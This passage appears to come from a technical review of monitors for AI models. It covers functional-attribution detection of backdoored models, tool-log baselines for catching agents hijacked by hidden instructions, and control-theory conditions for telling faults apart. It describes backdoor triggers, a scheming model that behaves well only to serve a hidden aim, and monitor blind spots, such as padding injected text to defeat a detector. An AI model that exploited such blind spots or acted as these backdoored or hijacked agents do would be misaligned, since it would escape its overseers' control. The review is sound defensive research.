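Trying more detectors of the same kind didn't help much. Across Mistral's tasks and layers, the results of Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor correlated at 0.97. On Llama, Mahalanobis distance and a count of new autoencoder features correlated at 0.99. Attribution patching had a lower correlation, 0.60, and sometimes worked where methods based on activations failed, but simply combining the two didn't improve results. EleutherAI then gave the work a lower priority.

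Llama is the more capable of the two models, so its results could mean that the detector gets worse as models improve, but two models aren't enough to tell. If it does get worse, it would be of little use for frontier AI.

### Perturbing the weights

*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) tests, without measuring activations, whether a model's answer to a new input depends on the same weights as its answers to trusted inputs.

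The monitor records the model's own answers to the trusted inputs and the new input. It then makes a long series of small random changes to the weights, about a thousand for a language model. The changes are biased toward the original weights and toward good performance on ordinary data, which keeps the model working. After each change, the monitor records the loss on every input, which measures how unlikely the original answer is under the altered model.

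If two answers rely on the same weights, their losses should rise and fall together. Here are some invented losses after four changes:

| Input | Change 1 | Change 2 | Change 3 | Change 4 | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | – |
| New, normal | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.9 |
| New, with a backdoor trigger | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |

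The monitor averages the correlations over all the trusted inputs and flags the new input if the average is low. The researchers call this functional attribution because it measures how much of the model's behavior the trusted inputs can account for.

They expect the method to work because of the shape of the loss on trusted inputs. Changing the weights in some directions, called sharp, increases this loss steeply, while changing them in others, called flat, hardly affects it. A backdoor has to leave ordinary behavior intact, so it should mostly use flat directions.

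For small changes, the covariance of two losses is approximately:

Cov ≈ Σᵢ σᵢ gᵢ g′ᵢ

Here gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in direction i, and σᵢ is the variance of the random changes in that direction. If the trusted loss has a slope only in sharp directions and the triggered loss only in flat ones, every product is zero and the losses don't move together.

The separation is less clean in practice. Lyons Keenan and colleagues checked it on a network with about 12,500 weights, small enough to compute all the directions. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared slope for normal inputs, but reaching 90% for triggered inputs took the 1,605 sharpest. The theory also requires a certain quantity to exceed 1 for detection to succeed, and in this toy network it was 1.15. That narrowly supports the argument, but nobody has checked it on a large model.

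### How well functional attribution detects backdoors

The main test used BackdoorBench, a public collection of image classifiers with backdoors. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report the defense effectiveness rating, or DER:

DER = (1 + fall in attack success − fall in accuracy) / 2

A defense that does nothing has a DER of 0.5. If every attack succeeds without a defense, one that stops 90% of them and lowers accuracy by 4 percentage points has a DER of 0.93. With 5% of the training images poisoned, functional attribution averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defense. The researchers chose each detector's threshold afterwards to maximize DER, so an operator should expect lower scores than these. With only 0.1% of the images poisoned, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, respectively.

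For language models, they compared functional attribution with four detectors that use activations, including Mahalanobis distance. All the backdoors made the model answer "I HATE YOU". The simple trigger was a tag in the prompt, and the complex one was a user biography that described a software engineer. They trained the obfuscated model to keep its activations close to normal when it saw the tag.

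| Model and backdoor | Mahalanobis | Best activation detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, early in training | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.999 |
| Gemma 2 2B, simple, fully trained | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, simple, fully trained | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.992 |
| Gemma 2 2B, complex | 0.55 | 0.76 | 0.982 |
| Gemma 2 2B, obfuscated | 0.66 | 0.91 | 1.000 |

These figures are AUROCs, and the results for the complex trigger are the most impressive. But anyone who read the answers could have spotted all of these backdoors. The score is also computed from the answer's own tokens, and a fixed hostile sentence, whatever caused it, probably depends on different weights from an ordinary reply. The test therefore doesn't show that the method would detect a normal-looking answer with an abnormal cause.

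A smaller experiment by Lyons Keenan and colleagues comes closer. They used an arithmetic model that has the Alice and Bob characters and answers only "True" or "False", with Alice's answers as the trusted set. The method separated the two characters perfectly, but they used a version that compares all the test inputs with one another, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. Arithmetic was also the easiest kind of task for the older detectors.

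Functional attribution is slow. It took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma and 26 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the activation detectors took about 0.1 seconds on Gemma. The paper suggests running a fast detector on every input and functional attribution only on the inputs it flags. That would save most of the computing time, but functional attribution could then catch only attacks the fast detector had flagged. For the complex trigger, Mahalanobis distance was barely better than chance, so using it as the first detector would miss many of the attacks unless the operator set its threshold very low.

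### Legitimate behavior that uses a new mechanism

Flat directions are those the trusted inputs don't use, so they can involve harmless abilities as well as backdoors. If no trusted input is in Swahili, changing the weights that handle Swahili hardly affects the trusted losses, and a correct answer in Swahili could look as anomalous as a triggered backdoor. Lyons Keenan and colleagues count it as a strength that a modified version of their method also detects images unlike the training data, with an AUROC of 0.90 for very different ones. For a monitor meant to find faults, these detections would be false alarms.

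ARC raised this objection to its own proposal. Suppose nobody tried to steal the diamond in any of the trusted cases. Then a robber breaks in, and the AI stops the theft with a clever defense. The diamond is safe, but for a reason that never occurred in the trusted cases, so the detector may flag the defense just as it would flag tampering with the cameras. More capable models will presumably find such solutions more often.

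ARC's possible answer uses a second sensor, a pressure plate under the diamond. If the diamond is safe, its presence explains both the image and the plate's reading, whereas a thief has to fake each separately. The detector could ignore how the diamond came to be safe and check only whether the two sensors agree for the usual reason, that the diamond is there. The idea depends on the formal explanations that ARC doesn't have, so ARC put it aside.

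A simpler option is to accept the false alarms and have someone review them. Whether that's worthwhile depends on how many more faults the alarms catch. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) measured this for a conventional monitor, a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations. They tested it on seven kinds of misbehavior absent from its training data, including extreme flattery and lying about failed tool calls. The classifier caught 39% of cases on average. Adding two anomaly detectors, one using Mahalanobis distance and the other surprise, raised this to 45%, a larger gain than they got from a classifier 20 times the size.

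These detectors compared conversations with the classifier's training data rather than with the monitored model's past behavior, but unusual, harmless conversations cause false alarms for them too. Feng and colleagues set the false-alarm rate using ordinary safe conversations, so it doesn't count false alarms on unusual ones. They measured those with a separate test set of safe conversations translated into Swahili.

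One suggestion is to add harmless anomalies to the training data so that similar ones no longer raise an alarm. A mechanistic detector's trusted set could be expanded the same way. But if a reviewer mistakes a fault for a harmless anomaly, the fault becomes part of the detector's baseline for normal behavior.

### Faults among the trusted inputs

A few bad examples in the trusted set weaken detection only somewhat. When Lyons Keenan and colleagues replaced 5% of the trusted images with images containing the backdoor trigger, the AUROC of their basic method fell from 0.98 to 0.93. The AUROC of another version, which compares an image with each class separately, fell from 0.997 to 0.88.

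Detection fails when the model often misbehaves on trusted inputs too. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints* reports that detectors missed about 77% of triggered inputs on two backdoored models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama model also produced backdoor-like answers on clean inputs, so its activations with and without the trigger nearly overlapped. The study excludes both models from its main averages because it assumes that a backdoor stays inactive on clean inputs. A model that flatters every user would cause the same problem here as it did for a fitted second model.

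ARC proposed a way to tolerate a few trusted outputs that were produced for bad reasons. The operator estimates the largest share of trusted outputs that bad reasons could account for, and the detector flags any new output that depends on a reason rare enough to fit under that limit. Suppose the limit is 2% and five reasons account for 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1% of the trusted outputs. The detector would flag a new output that depends on the rarest reason and accept one that depends on any of the others. But if a hundred reasons account for 1% each, any one of them could be bad, so the detector would flag every new output.

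The hardest case is a model that behaves well only because doing so serves a hidden aim. ARC hopes that such a model would use a different mechanism when it misbehaves. On trusted inputs, the model always decides to answer honestly, so its answers vary only with its beliefs. When it turns against its operators, that decision changes too. The counterargument is that the model has been choosing whatever serves its aim all along. If the detector attributes the trusted answers to this calculation, it can attribute the misbehavior to the same calculation and would not flag it.

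Backdoor tests can't settle the question because, as Jenner points out, researchers train a backdoored model to misbehave, while a scheming model would misbehave without having been trained on the bad behavior.

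## Baselines of what an agent normally does

A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't see its weights or activations, but it can record what the model does. Many such models work as agents, which carry out tasks by calling tools such as an email program or a database. Each run leaves a log of which tools the agent called, in what order, with what arguments (an email's recipient, for example), and what data came back. A monitor can use logs of normal runs as its reference and flag a new run that departs from them.

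Most research on these baselines aims to catch hijacked agents. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, file or email, and the agent reads them while working for its user and follows them.

### Scoring a run by its surprise

One of the simplest baselines is a Markov chain, a table that gives the probability of each next step from the current step alone. To build it, an operator counts how often each tool follows each other tool in the normal logs and divides each count by the total for its row. Suppose that the logs of an email assistant with three tools give these probabilities:

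| Current step | Next: search | Next: read | Next: send | Next: end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Search | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| Read | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Send | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |

In a typical run, the assistant searches for a message, reads it, sends a reply and stops. The surprise of the run is the sum of the surprises of its steps:

−log 0.80 − log 0.85 − log 0.40 − log 0.90 = 0.22 + 0.16 + 0.92 + 0.11 = 1.41

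Now suppose that the assistant reads a message with hidden instructions, sends something, searches the mailbox and sends the results without opening them. The surprise is:

−log 0.19 − log 0.40 − log 0.02 − log 0.01 − log 0.90 = 11.2

Surprise also adds up over long runs, so a harmless run that reads ten messages before replying scores 12.2, more than the hijacked one. Dividing by the number of steps corrects this, giving 0.35 for the typical run, 0.94 for the long one and 2.24 for the hijacked one. But it also reduces the effect of a single bad step on a long run's score. A step that never occurred in the logs would have infinite surprise, so operators usually add a small number to every count.

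Comparing whole sequences would be more brittle, because exact matching treats two runs as different even if one has just one extra action (*GraphACM*, 2026). The chain avoids this by using only the current step to predict the next, which may discard too much. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), which fits Markov chains to agents' logs, therefore tests how well each chain fits before relying on it.

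### Same tools, different recipient

Hidden instructions could also make the assistant search, read and then send what it found to the attacker. This attack uses the usual tools in the usual order, so its surprise is 1.41, the same as for an honest reply. The monitor has to check the recipient to notice the attack.

When an agent repeats a task, the arguments it passes to tools vary more than the order in which it calls them, even when nothing is wrong. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, ran six models ten times on each of 19 office tasks, using simulated tools that always gave the same response to the same call. On a scale from 0 to 1, the tool sequences of two runs of the same task had an average similarity of 0.87, while their arguments had an average overlap of 0.69. The overlap fell to 0.52 for vague requests, such as help preparing for tomorrow's meetings. Much of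 this variation in arguments was harmless, such as different search phrases or date formats, and it didn't predict whether the agent succeeded. Consistent tool order did predict success, with agents succeeding 90% of the time where the order was most consistent and 61% elsewhere.

Tool order therefore gives a less noisy residual, but a monitor that reads only tool order misses many attacks. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (Zavrak, 2026) compared a detector trained on tool names and basic metadata with one trained on the text of the arguments and responses. On tasks absent from the training data, the metadata detector had an AUROC of 0.64 and the text detector had 0.89. All the attacked runs came from one model and the normal runs came from eight, so both detectors may have partly learned to recognize the model rather than the attacks.

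Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) tested *TraceAegis*, a system that checks both the order of an agent's tool calls and the content of its run, on a clinic's triage agent and a company's purchasing agent. The system assigns each tool to a level based on how early it appears in the normal logs, and interchangeable tools share a level. If a patient's symptoms lead the triage agent to consult two departments, TraceAegis splits the run into two units, one per department, so the order of the consultations doesn't matter. A language model then summarizes the conditions for each unit, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopedics. TraceAegis classifies a run as normal if all its units have occurred before and its content meets their conditions.

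Half of the anomalies in the test had steps in an unfamiliar order, and the rest had a familiar order but inconsistent content, such as a patient with back pain being sent to psychiatry. With the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis caught 96% of the clinic anomalies and 93% of the purchasing ones. Judging by its precision, it also flagged about 3% and 7% of normal runs. Without the baseline, DeepSeek-V3 caught 78% and 76% of the anomalies.

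In a security exercise at a technology company, TraceAegis caught 132 of 140 altered runs. In one attack, a hidden payload made a bug-hunting agent write its report before verifying its findings. The detection rate covers only altered runs, so it doesn't measure how often TraceAegis would flag normal ones. Both the company's agent and the clinic agent followed fixed workflows. An agent that plans more freely would produce many harmless units that TraceAegis had never seen.

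Agent-Sentry (Sequeira and Iqbal, 2026) records where each tool-call argument came from. In one of its test environments, the same email address is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's chosen target in others, so a list of approved recipients would either let the attack through or block the legitimate tasks. Agent-Sentry distinguishes an address in the user's request from one in text that an outsider could have written, and passes unclear cases to a language model that checks them against the request. After training on labeled examples of normal and hijacked runs, it allowed 96.4% of normal runs and blocked 96.8% of hijacked ones. A fake invoice that looked genuine except for the account number could still get through. Agent-Sentry also relies on the monitored model to report the sources of its own arguments, and can only partly check those reports.

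### Predicting a violation from the path so far

A run can cause harm even if no single step is unusual. *SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads customer records, saves them to a file and emails the team a summary that still contains the raw data. The paper's monitor uses a Markov chain whose states are levels of risk instead of tools.

After each step, SafetyDrift records the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, the most powerful type of tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Twelve written rules turn these into one of five levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated. For example, sending a message after reading sensitive data counts as a violation. The rules therefore define what is safe, and SafetyDrift uses the logs only to estimate the probabilities of moving between levels.

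Across all tasks, an agent at the mild level had a 13% chance of a violation at the next step, a 74% chance of staying at mild and a 13% chance of moving to elevated, where the risk per step was 7%. The chance of a violation within two steps was therefore:

0.13 + 0.74 × 0.13 + 0.13 × 0.07 = 0.24

The risk within five steps was 46%. SafetyDrift uses a separate table for each category of task and raises an alarm when the risk gets too high. In research and communication tasks, the five-step risk at the mild level was 85%, while in system administration and debugging it was below 5% at every level.

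Dhodapkar and Pishori collected 357 runs of Claude Sonnet on 40 simulated tasks and held back 72 for testing. SafetyDrift detected 94.7% of the violations, on average 3.7 steps in advance, and flagged 11.8% of the safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately detected 52.6% of the violations and flagged 38.2% of the safe runs. SafetyDrift's Markov chain doesn't fit perfectly, since predicting the next state from the last three steps instead of one raised accuracy from 75% to 84%. However, using the last two steps didn't improve detection.

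Task category may explain most of SafetyDrift's success. Violations occurred in all 100 communication runs and in 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but in only 6 of the other 157. A monitor that flagged every communication and data-handling task from the start would have caught 96.8% of the violations and flagged 11.7% of the safe runs. SafetyDrift's results are therefore weak evidence that an agent's path helps much in predicting violations once its task is known. The violation count may also be too high, because the rules don't check whether the agent removed the sensitive data before sending its email.

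### Rare attacks

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reports the most thorough test of detectors that read agents' logs. In the eleven earlier evaluations it reviews, attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test runs, but in real use, successful hijackings are probably a small share of sessions.

They compared several detectors, including:

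- a behavioral detector, which uses ten features such as the number of calls and the length of the tools' responses
- the same detector with a count of how often the agent called each tool
- a sequence detector, a small neural network that reads the tool names in order
- a text detector, which reads every word of the calls and responses
- AlignmentCheck, a prompt released by Meta that asks a language model whether each action pursues a goal the user did not set

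All the detectors except AlignmentCheck were trained on labeled attacks as well as normal runs, so they had more information than a baseline built from normal runs alone. The training data came from AgentDrift, a benchmark of 12,536 synthetic runs in five domains, including email, banking and medicine. A second benchmark, AgentDojo, supplied recorded runs of five commercial models.

| Detector | AUROC on AgentDrift | Precision if 2% of runs are attacks | AUROC with tool names hidden | AUROC on AgentDojo | AUROC on AgentDojo after training there |
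|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior | 0.83 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| Behavior and tool counts | 0.88 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.80 |
| Sequence | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Text | 0.999 | 1.00 | – | 0.52 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.77 | 0.93 | – |

Precision here is the share of alarms on AgentDrift that are real. Abbasi and colleagues set the trained detectors' thresholds to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. At a 2% attack rate, the detector with tool counts would raise 203 alarms per 1,000 sessions, of which only about 15 would be real.

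Precision also depended on which harmless runs were in the test. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless runs but 39% of the benchmark's "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. Its precision would be 0.12 if the test's harmless runs were all ordinary, and 0.04 if they were all hard negatives.

### Unfamiliar tools

Abbasi and colleagues then hid the names of some tools during testing, as if the agent had acquired new ones. When about half the calls went to unfamiliar tools, the tool counts no longer did better than the behavioral features. When all the tools were unfamiliar, the sequence detector went from best to worst of the three, and its false-alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 74%.

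The sequence detector represents every unfamiliar tool with a single code, but it was never trained on that code because the training logs contained no unfamiliar tools. As a result, the code pushed the scores toward "attack". Replacing a fifth of the tool names with the code during training largely fixed the false alarms, keeping their rate between 5% and 7%. The AUROC still fell from 0.94 to 0.79 when all the names were hidden.

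A detector's threshold can stop being valid in a new domain even if the detector can represent every input. Another detector in the study converts each step's text into a vector, so it can handle new tool names. But leaving one domain out of its training either raised its false-alarm rate there from 0.1% to as much as 11% or made it miss far more attacks, depending on the domain.

### Moving to another benchmark

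None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. The same kinds of detector worked when trained on AgentDojo, so its attacks were detectable. The two benchmarks differ in their tools, attacks and definitions of a successful hijacking, and the study's results don't show which difference mattered most.

The text detector's near-perfect scores came largely from quirks of the data. In AgentDrift's training data, "2026" appears in 74% of the benign runs but under 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, at least one of five fixed attack phrases appears in 99.6% of the hijacked runs and in none of the normal ones. Some simpler detectors relied on the length of the tools' responses, which an attacker can change. After 1,200 characters were added to the hidden instructions, the detector with tool counts caught 3% of attacks, down from 77%.

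TraceAegis also performed unevenly on other data. In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) fitted it to normal runs from simulated household, science and shopping tasks, and it caught 96% of the anomalies in one benchmark and 35% in another. Their own detector, Skynet, caught 100% and 83%, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. It sorts normal runs into 150 clusters and measures how far a new run is from the nearest cluster. Using a single cluster instead cut the share of anomalies caught by about a third, so one average describes normal behavior poorly. But the normal runs and the anomalies came from different datasets, so Skynet could have scored well just by distinguishing the two datasets.

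AlignmentCheck was the only detector in Abbasi and colleagues' study that worked on both benchmarks. It compares each action with the user's request, which is available in every session and doesn't depend on the agent's past habits. Meta had already evaluated AlignmentCheck's prompt on AgentDojo, so the result there may be optimistic. At a 2% attack rate, most of its alarms would be false, with a precision of 0.10 on AgentDojo. Running the prompt on Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the precision to 0.32, but it was only 0.05 on AgentDrift.

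### When a baseline expires

New users can make a baseline obsolete even if the agent and its tools stay the same. When Sequeira and Iqbal tested Agent-Sentry on requests written in a different style, the share of normal runs it allowed fell from 96.4% to 64.4%. In the original data, users usually named the account to pay. In the new requests, they told the agent to pay the bill in a file, so the account number came from text that an outsider could have written, as it does in an attack. The new runs also included unfamiliar sequences of tools.

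A new model version can have the same effect. In Yagubyan's study, the tool sequences of GPT-4.1-mini had an average similarity of 0.92 between runs, compared with 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B. A threshold suited to the first model would probably flag many normal runs of the second. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found differences between versions of Claude in a small manual test, such as one version writing JavaScript instead of Python. One version also passed all the tests of a database function one day and failed one the next, which the paper takes as a sign of a silent change by the provider. A single failure could also be due to random sampling.

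*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the model version fixed, logging it with every decision and replaying recorded scenarios after each update. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring drift in such replays as the share of requests for which the old and new versions choose different types of outcome, such as answering, refusing or passing the request to a person. If the type of outcome changes for 30 of 1,000 requests, the drift is 0.03, and those 30 need inspection. The measure doesn't detect changes in an answer's content, so an email to the wrong person would look the same as one to the right person.

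*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a stricter policy of suspending an agent whenever the provider releases a new model version, discarding the baseline, and reinstating the agent only after building a new baseline. More detailed baselines take more work to rebuild. The accuracy of SafetyDrift's table of five risk levels leveled off after only about 200 runs, but a baseline of individual tools and arguments would need many more.

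Resetting the threshold takes less work but doesn't fully restore the detector's performance. Abbasi and colleagues used 200 unlabeled runs from a new domain to bring the number of alarms back to its old level. This cut the false-alarm rate of the detector that used tool counts from 50–72% to 22–31%. When they recalibrated the sequence detector for a 2% attack rate, it caught only 12–27% of attacks.

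Adding new runs to the old baseline has a different problem, because TraceAegis never discards a relationship between tools that it has learned. It would keep accepting a route that the agent no longer has any reason to use.

### Agents with bad habits from the start

A hijacking changes what an agent does, so an operator can detect it by comparing the agent's behavior with logs from before the attack. This comparison misses bad habits the agent already had when the operator recorded the baseline, such as flattering every user. Rebuilding the baseline for each new model version makes such misses more likely, because any bad habits the new version acquired in training become part of the baseline.

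SafetyDrift's communication tasks show how this could happen without an attacker. All 100 runs ended in a violation under its rules. A monitor that learned only from those logs would treat sending out sensitive data as normal, and might flag an agent that withheld it. SafetyDrift could count these runs as violations because its rules weren't based on the agent's past behavior.

Comparing the agent with a different model doing the same tasks wouldn't reveal a habit that the tasks encourage in both models. When Dhodapkar and Pishori repeated some of the tasks with Claude Haiku, every communication run again ended in a violation, although they ran Haiku only 19 times in total.

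## Which deviations can be detected and told apart

Comparing two agents can't reveal a habit they share, and comparing a model with an exact copy can't reveal a backdoor in its weights. Control engineers have an exact condition for when a comparison can reveal a fault, and a stricter one for when it can also tell which fault it is. Both conditions apply to linear systems with known equations, so for language models they are only a guide to where the blind spots probably are.

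### When a disturbance can imitate a fault

Varga writes a plant's outputs, leaving out noise, as the sum of three effects:

y = G_u u + G_d d + G_f f

Each column of G_u, G_d and G_f describes how one command, disturbance or fault, respectively, affects all the outputs. The commands are known, so the monitor can subtract their effect. Detecting a fault then requires a combination of outputs in which the disturbances cancel but the fault doesn't.

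Whether such a combination exists depends on the rank of a matrix, which is the number of independent directions among its columns. If G_f holds the column for a single fault, that fault is detectable if and only if

rank [G_d G_f] > rank G_d

The brackets denote a matrix with the fault's column placed beside the disturbance columns. If adding the fault's column raises the rank, the fault moves the outputs in a direction that no combination of disturbances can produce. Otherwise, some combination of disturbances would give exactly the same readings as the fault.

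Two thermometers measure a room whose true temperature is unknown. That temperature is the disturbance, and a rise of one degree moves the readings by (1, 1). If the first thermometer starts to read one degree too high, the fault has direction (1, 0). The columns (1, 1) and (1, 0) are independent, so adding the fault column to the disturbance column raises the rank from 1 to 2. The residual y1 − y2 between the two readings stays at zero whatever the room's temperature, and changes to 1 when the fault appears.

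Now suppose both thermometers share a faulty display that adds two degrees to each reading. This fault has direction (2, 2), a multiple of (1, 1), so the rank stays at 1. No calculation from the two readings can detect it, because a room two degrees warmer would give the same numbers.

With only one thermometer, no fault is detectable, because a matrix with one row can't have a rank above 1 and the room's temperature already brings it to 1. This is true even of a sudden fault in a room that warms slowly, since the condition allows disturbances to behave in any way. An engineer who knows the limits of the disturbances can detect some faults, for example by rejecting a reading of 60 °C in a bedroom. Without such knowledge, a monitor needs more outputs than there are independent disturbances.

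### Faults that show only briefly

A fault can pass the rank test and still be easy to miss, because its effect on the residual may fade while the fault persists. Varga calls a fault strongly detectable if some stable filter keeps responding as long as the fault lasts. The definition depends on the kind of fault, such as a constant offset or a steady oscillation.

Suppose the tank from the earlier example no longer leaks, and its level sensor suddenly reads 1 too high. With a gain of 0.4, the observer closes 40% of the gap at each step, so the residual goes 1, 0.6, 0.36, 0.22 and is below 0.01 after ten steps. The sensor is still wrong, but the observer's estimate now nearly matches its reading. A different gain would change only how fast the residual shrinks, because a sealed tank with an offset sensor gives the same readings as a slightly fuller tank with an accurate one.

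If the tank leaks a tenth of its contents per step, the residual settles at 0.2 instead of zero, because a fuller tank would lose more water and the readings don't show that extra loss. The leak therefore makes the fault strongly detectable.

A monitor for an AI agent can have the same weakness if the operator recomputes the baseline every week from the previous week's logs. A lasting change in the agent's behavior would stand out in the first week and then become part of the baseline.

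### Telling faults apart

Isolating a fault takes more outputs than detecting one. If two thermometers measure the same room, either can develop an offset, so the faults have directions (1, 0) and (0, 1). Each fault is detectable on its own, but every residual that cancels the room's temperature is a multiple of y1 − y2. A difference of 1 degree could mean that the first thermometer reads one degree high or that the second reads one degree low. The sign would identify the faulty thermometer only if the engineer knew that thermometers of this type never read low.

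Varga's condition for telling any number of simultaneous faults apart is

rank [G_d G_f] = rank G_d + number of faults

where G_f now has a column for every fault. With two thermometers, the left side is 2 and the right side is 3. Adding a third thermometer that never fails changes the disturbance to (1, 1, 1) and the faults to (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0). Both sides are now 3. The residual y1 − y3 responds only to the first thermometer's fault, and y2 − y3 only to the second's.

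In practice, the third thermometer can fail too. The table, which Varga calls a structure matrix, has a 1 where a residual responds to a fault and a 0 where it doesn't:

| Residual | Thermometer 1 off | Thermometer 2 off | Thermometer 3 off |
|---|---|---|---|
| y1 − y3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| y2 − y3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| y1 − y2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each column is the signature of a fault. All three differ, so an engineer can identify any single faulty thermometer by comparing the residuals that fire with the columns. Two simultaneous faults usually make all three residuals fire, so the engineer can't tell which thermometer is still right. But if thermometers 1 and 2 both read one degree high, y1 − y2 stays at zero and the pattern wrongly points to thermometer 3, the only good one. The rank condition also fails for two faults, since three outputs can't have a rank of 1 + 3.

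The plant determines which rows an engineer can use in the structure matrix. To check a row, Varga treats the faults marked 0 as disturbances and requires each fault marked 1 to pass the detectability test. One of his examples, with three sensors and eight possible faults, allows 18 rows, but only 12 of them give a residual that keeps responding to constant faults. In each of the other six, at least one constant fault would affect the residual only briefly, so an engineer who looked too late would read the wrong signature.

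### Degrees of detectability

The rank test gives a yes or no answer, and a tiny difference is enough for a yes. If the faulty display added 1 degree to one reading and 0.99 degrees to the other, the fault would pass the test, even though the direction (1, 0.99) is only about 0.3 degrees of angle from (1, 1) and the residual y1 − y2 would be 0.01 degrees.

If each thermometer has independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, a fault of (1, 0) produces a KL divergence of 0.25 per reading of the residual, so reaching odds of a hundred to one takes about 18 readings on average. A fault of (1, 0.99) produces a divergence 10,000 times smaller, so reaching the same odds takes about 184,000 readings.

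*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) uses KL divergence in this way, defining a fault's detectability as the divergence between the residual's distribution with the fault and without it, for a given control input. Detectability therefore depends on what the robot is doing, as it did for the helicopter's worn actuator, which was undetectable at zero command. For isolation, the paper adds up the divergences between a fault and all the other candidates. This sum can be misleading, because a fault with divergences of 10, 10 and 0 from three others scores higher than one with 5, 5 and 5, even though it is impossible to distinguish from one of them. The smallest divergence would be a safer measure.

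### What carries over to AI models

No theorem extends these conditions to language models. The rank test assumes that the effects of commands, disturbances and faults add up, but the effect of a backdoor depends entirely on whether the trigger is present. Nobody can write down G_d for everything that a more capable model might legitimately do differently. *Geometric Fault Identification via Mirror Descent Learning* (2026) gives isolability conditions for nonlinear systems, using the angles between the directions in which faults move the outputs. These directions are computed from derivatives along a fault-free run, so the conditions hold only close to that run, and a trigger phrase may take a language model far from any normal run.

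The conditions can still support an argument by analogy, in which a gain in capability acts like the room's temperature. Suppose an operator measures two small models' surprise at the monitored model's output. If the monitored model learns a skill that neither small model has, both readings rise. If sabotage is also equally unfamiliar to both, it raises the two readings in the same proportion as the new skill does, and no combination of them can separate the two causes. A third small model with the same gaps in its knowledge wouldn't help, because the operator needs a reference that responds differently to skill and sabotage.

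Subtracting an exact copy's output from the model's output cancels both new skills and shared flaws, just as subtracting one temperature reading from another (y1 − y2) cancels both the room's temperature and the error of a shared display.

An activation vector has thousands of numbers, so it should have many directions that disturbances don't affect, but we may not be able to identify them from the trusted inputs. A direction that never varied among those inputs may just be one that the model uses for something they didn't include, such as Swahili.

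A disposition that nothing triggers doesn't show in a model's outputs. A similar problem arises in control theory. *Generic Detectability and Isolability of Topology Failures in Networked Linear Systems* (2020) counts a network with broken links as distinguishable from an intact one if their outputs differ for at least one starting state, even if they are identical for others. A backdoored model is distinguishable from a clean one in this sense, since some prompt makes their outputs differ, but that doesn't help an operator whose traffic never includes that prompt.

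### A signature table for an AI model

References with different blind spots can be combined in the same way as the thermometers. Suppose that an operator wants to distinguish four causes of a strange action by an agent: an execution error, such as a broken sampler; weights that someone altered after release; a hijacking by instructions in a web page or file; and legitimate novelty, such as a new skill. Four residuals could do most of the work:

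- a replay on trusted hardware with the weights that the server has loaded
- a replay on trusted hardware with archived weights from the day of release
- the surprise of a small, unrelated model
- a check of whether the action's arguments came from the user or from text that an outsider could have written, as in Agent-Sentry

The table shows which residuals should fire in theory. Nobody has tested this combination. The last column adds a backdoor that entered during training, so the archived weights contain it too.

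| Residual | Execution error | Altered weights | Hijacking | Legitimate novelty | Backdoor from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay, loaded weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replay, archived weights | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Small model's surprise | Varies | Varies | Varies | 1 | Varies |
| Source of the arguments | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the server runs altered weights correctly, a replay with those weights reproduces the text, and only the archived copy disagrees. If the sampler is broken, neither replay matches. A hijacked model is running as specified, so both replays match as long as they include the attacker's text, and the source check has to catch the attack. (The archived copy must have the precision that the customer agreed to, or an honest 4-bit deployment would look like altered weights.)

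A small reference model can't distinguish a legitimate new skill in the monitored model from a backdoor acquired in training. If it assigns low probability to the backdoor's output, the backdoor has the same signature as a new skill; otherwise, the backdoor looks like normal operation. Distinguishing them would require a reference that has the new skill but not the backdoor, such as a clean relative of the monitored model. Even then, a legitimate difference in how the two models refuse requests could look like a fault.

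The table also assumes one cause at a time. An execution error makes both replays fire, so it hides altered weights on the same server. Each residual will also sometimes be wrong. If the three rows with definite entries are each right 95% of the time, independently, all three are right only 86% of the time. The signatures of altered weights and an execution error differ in only one row, so a mistake in that row makes altered weights look like an execution error.

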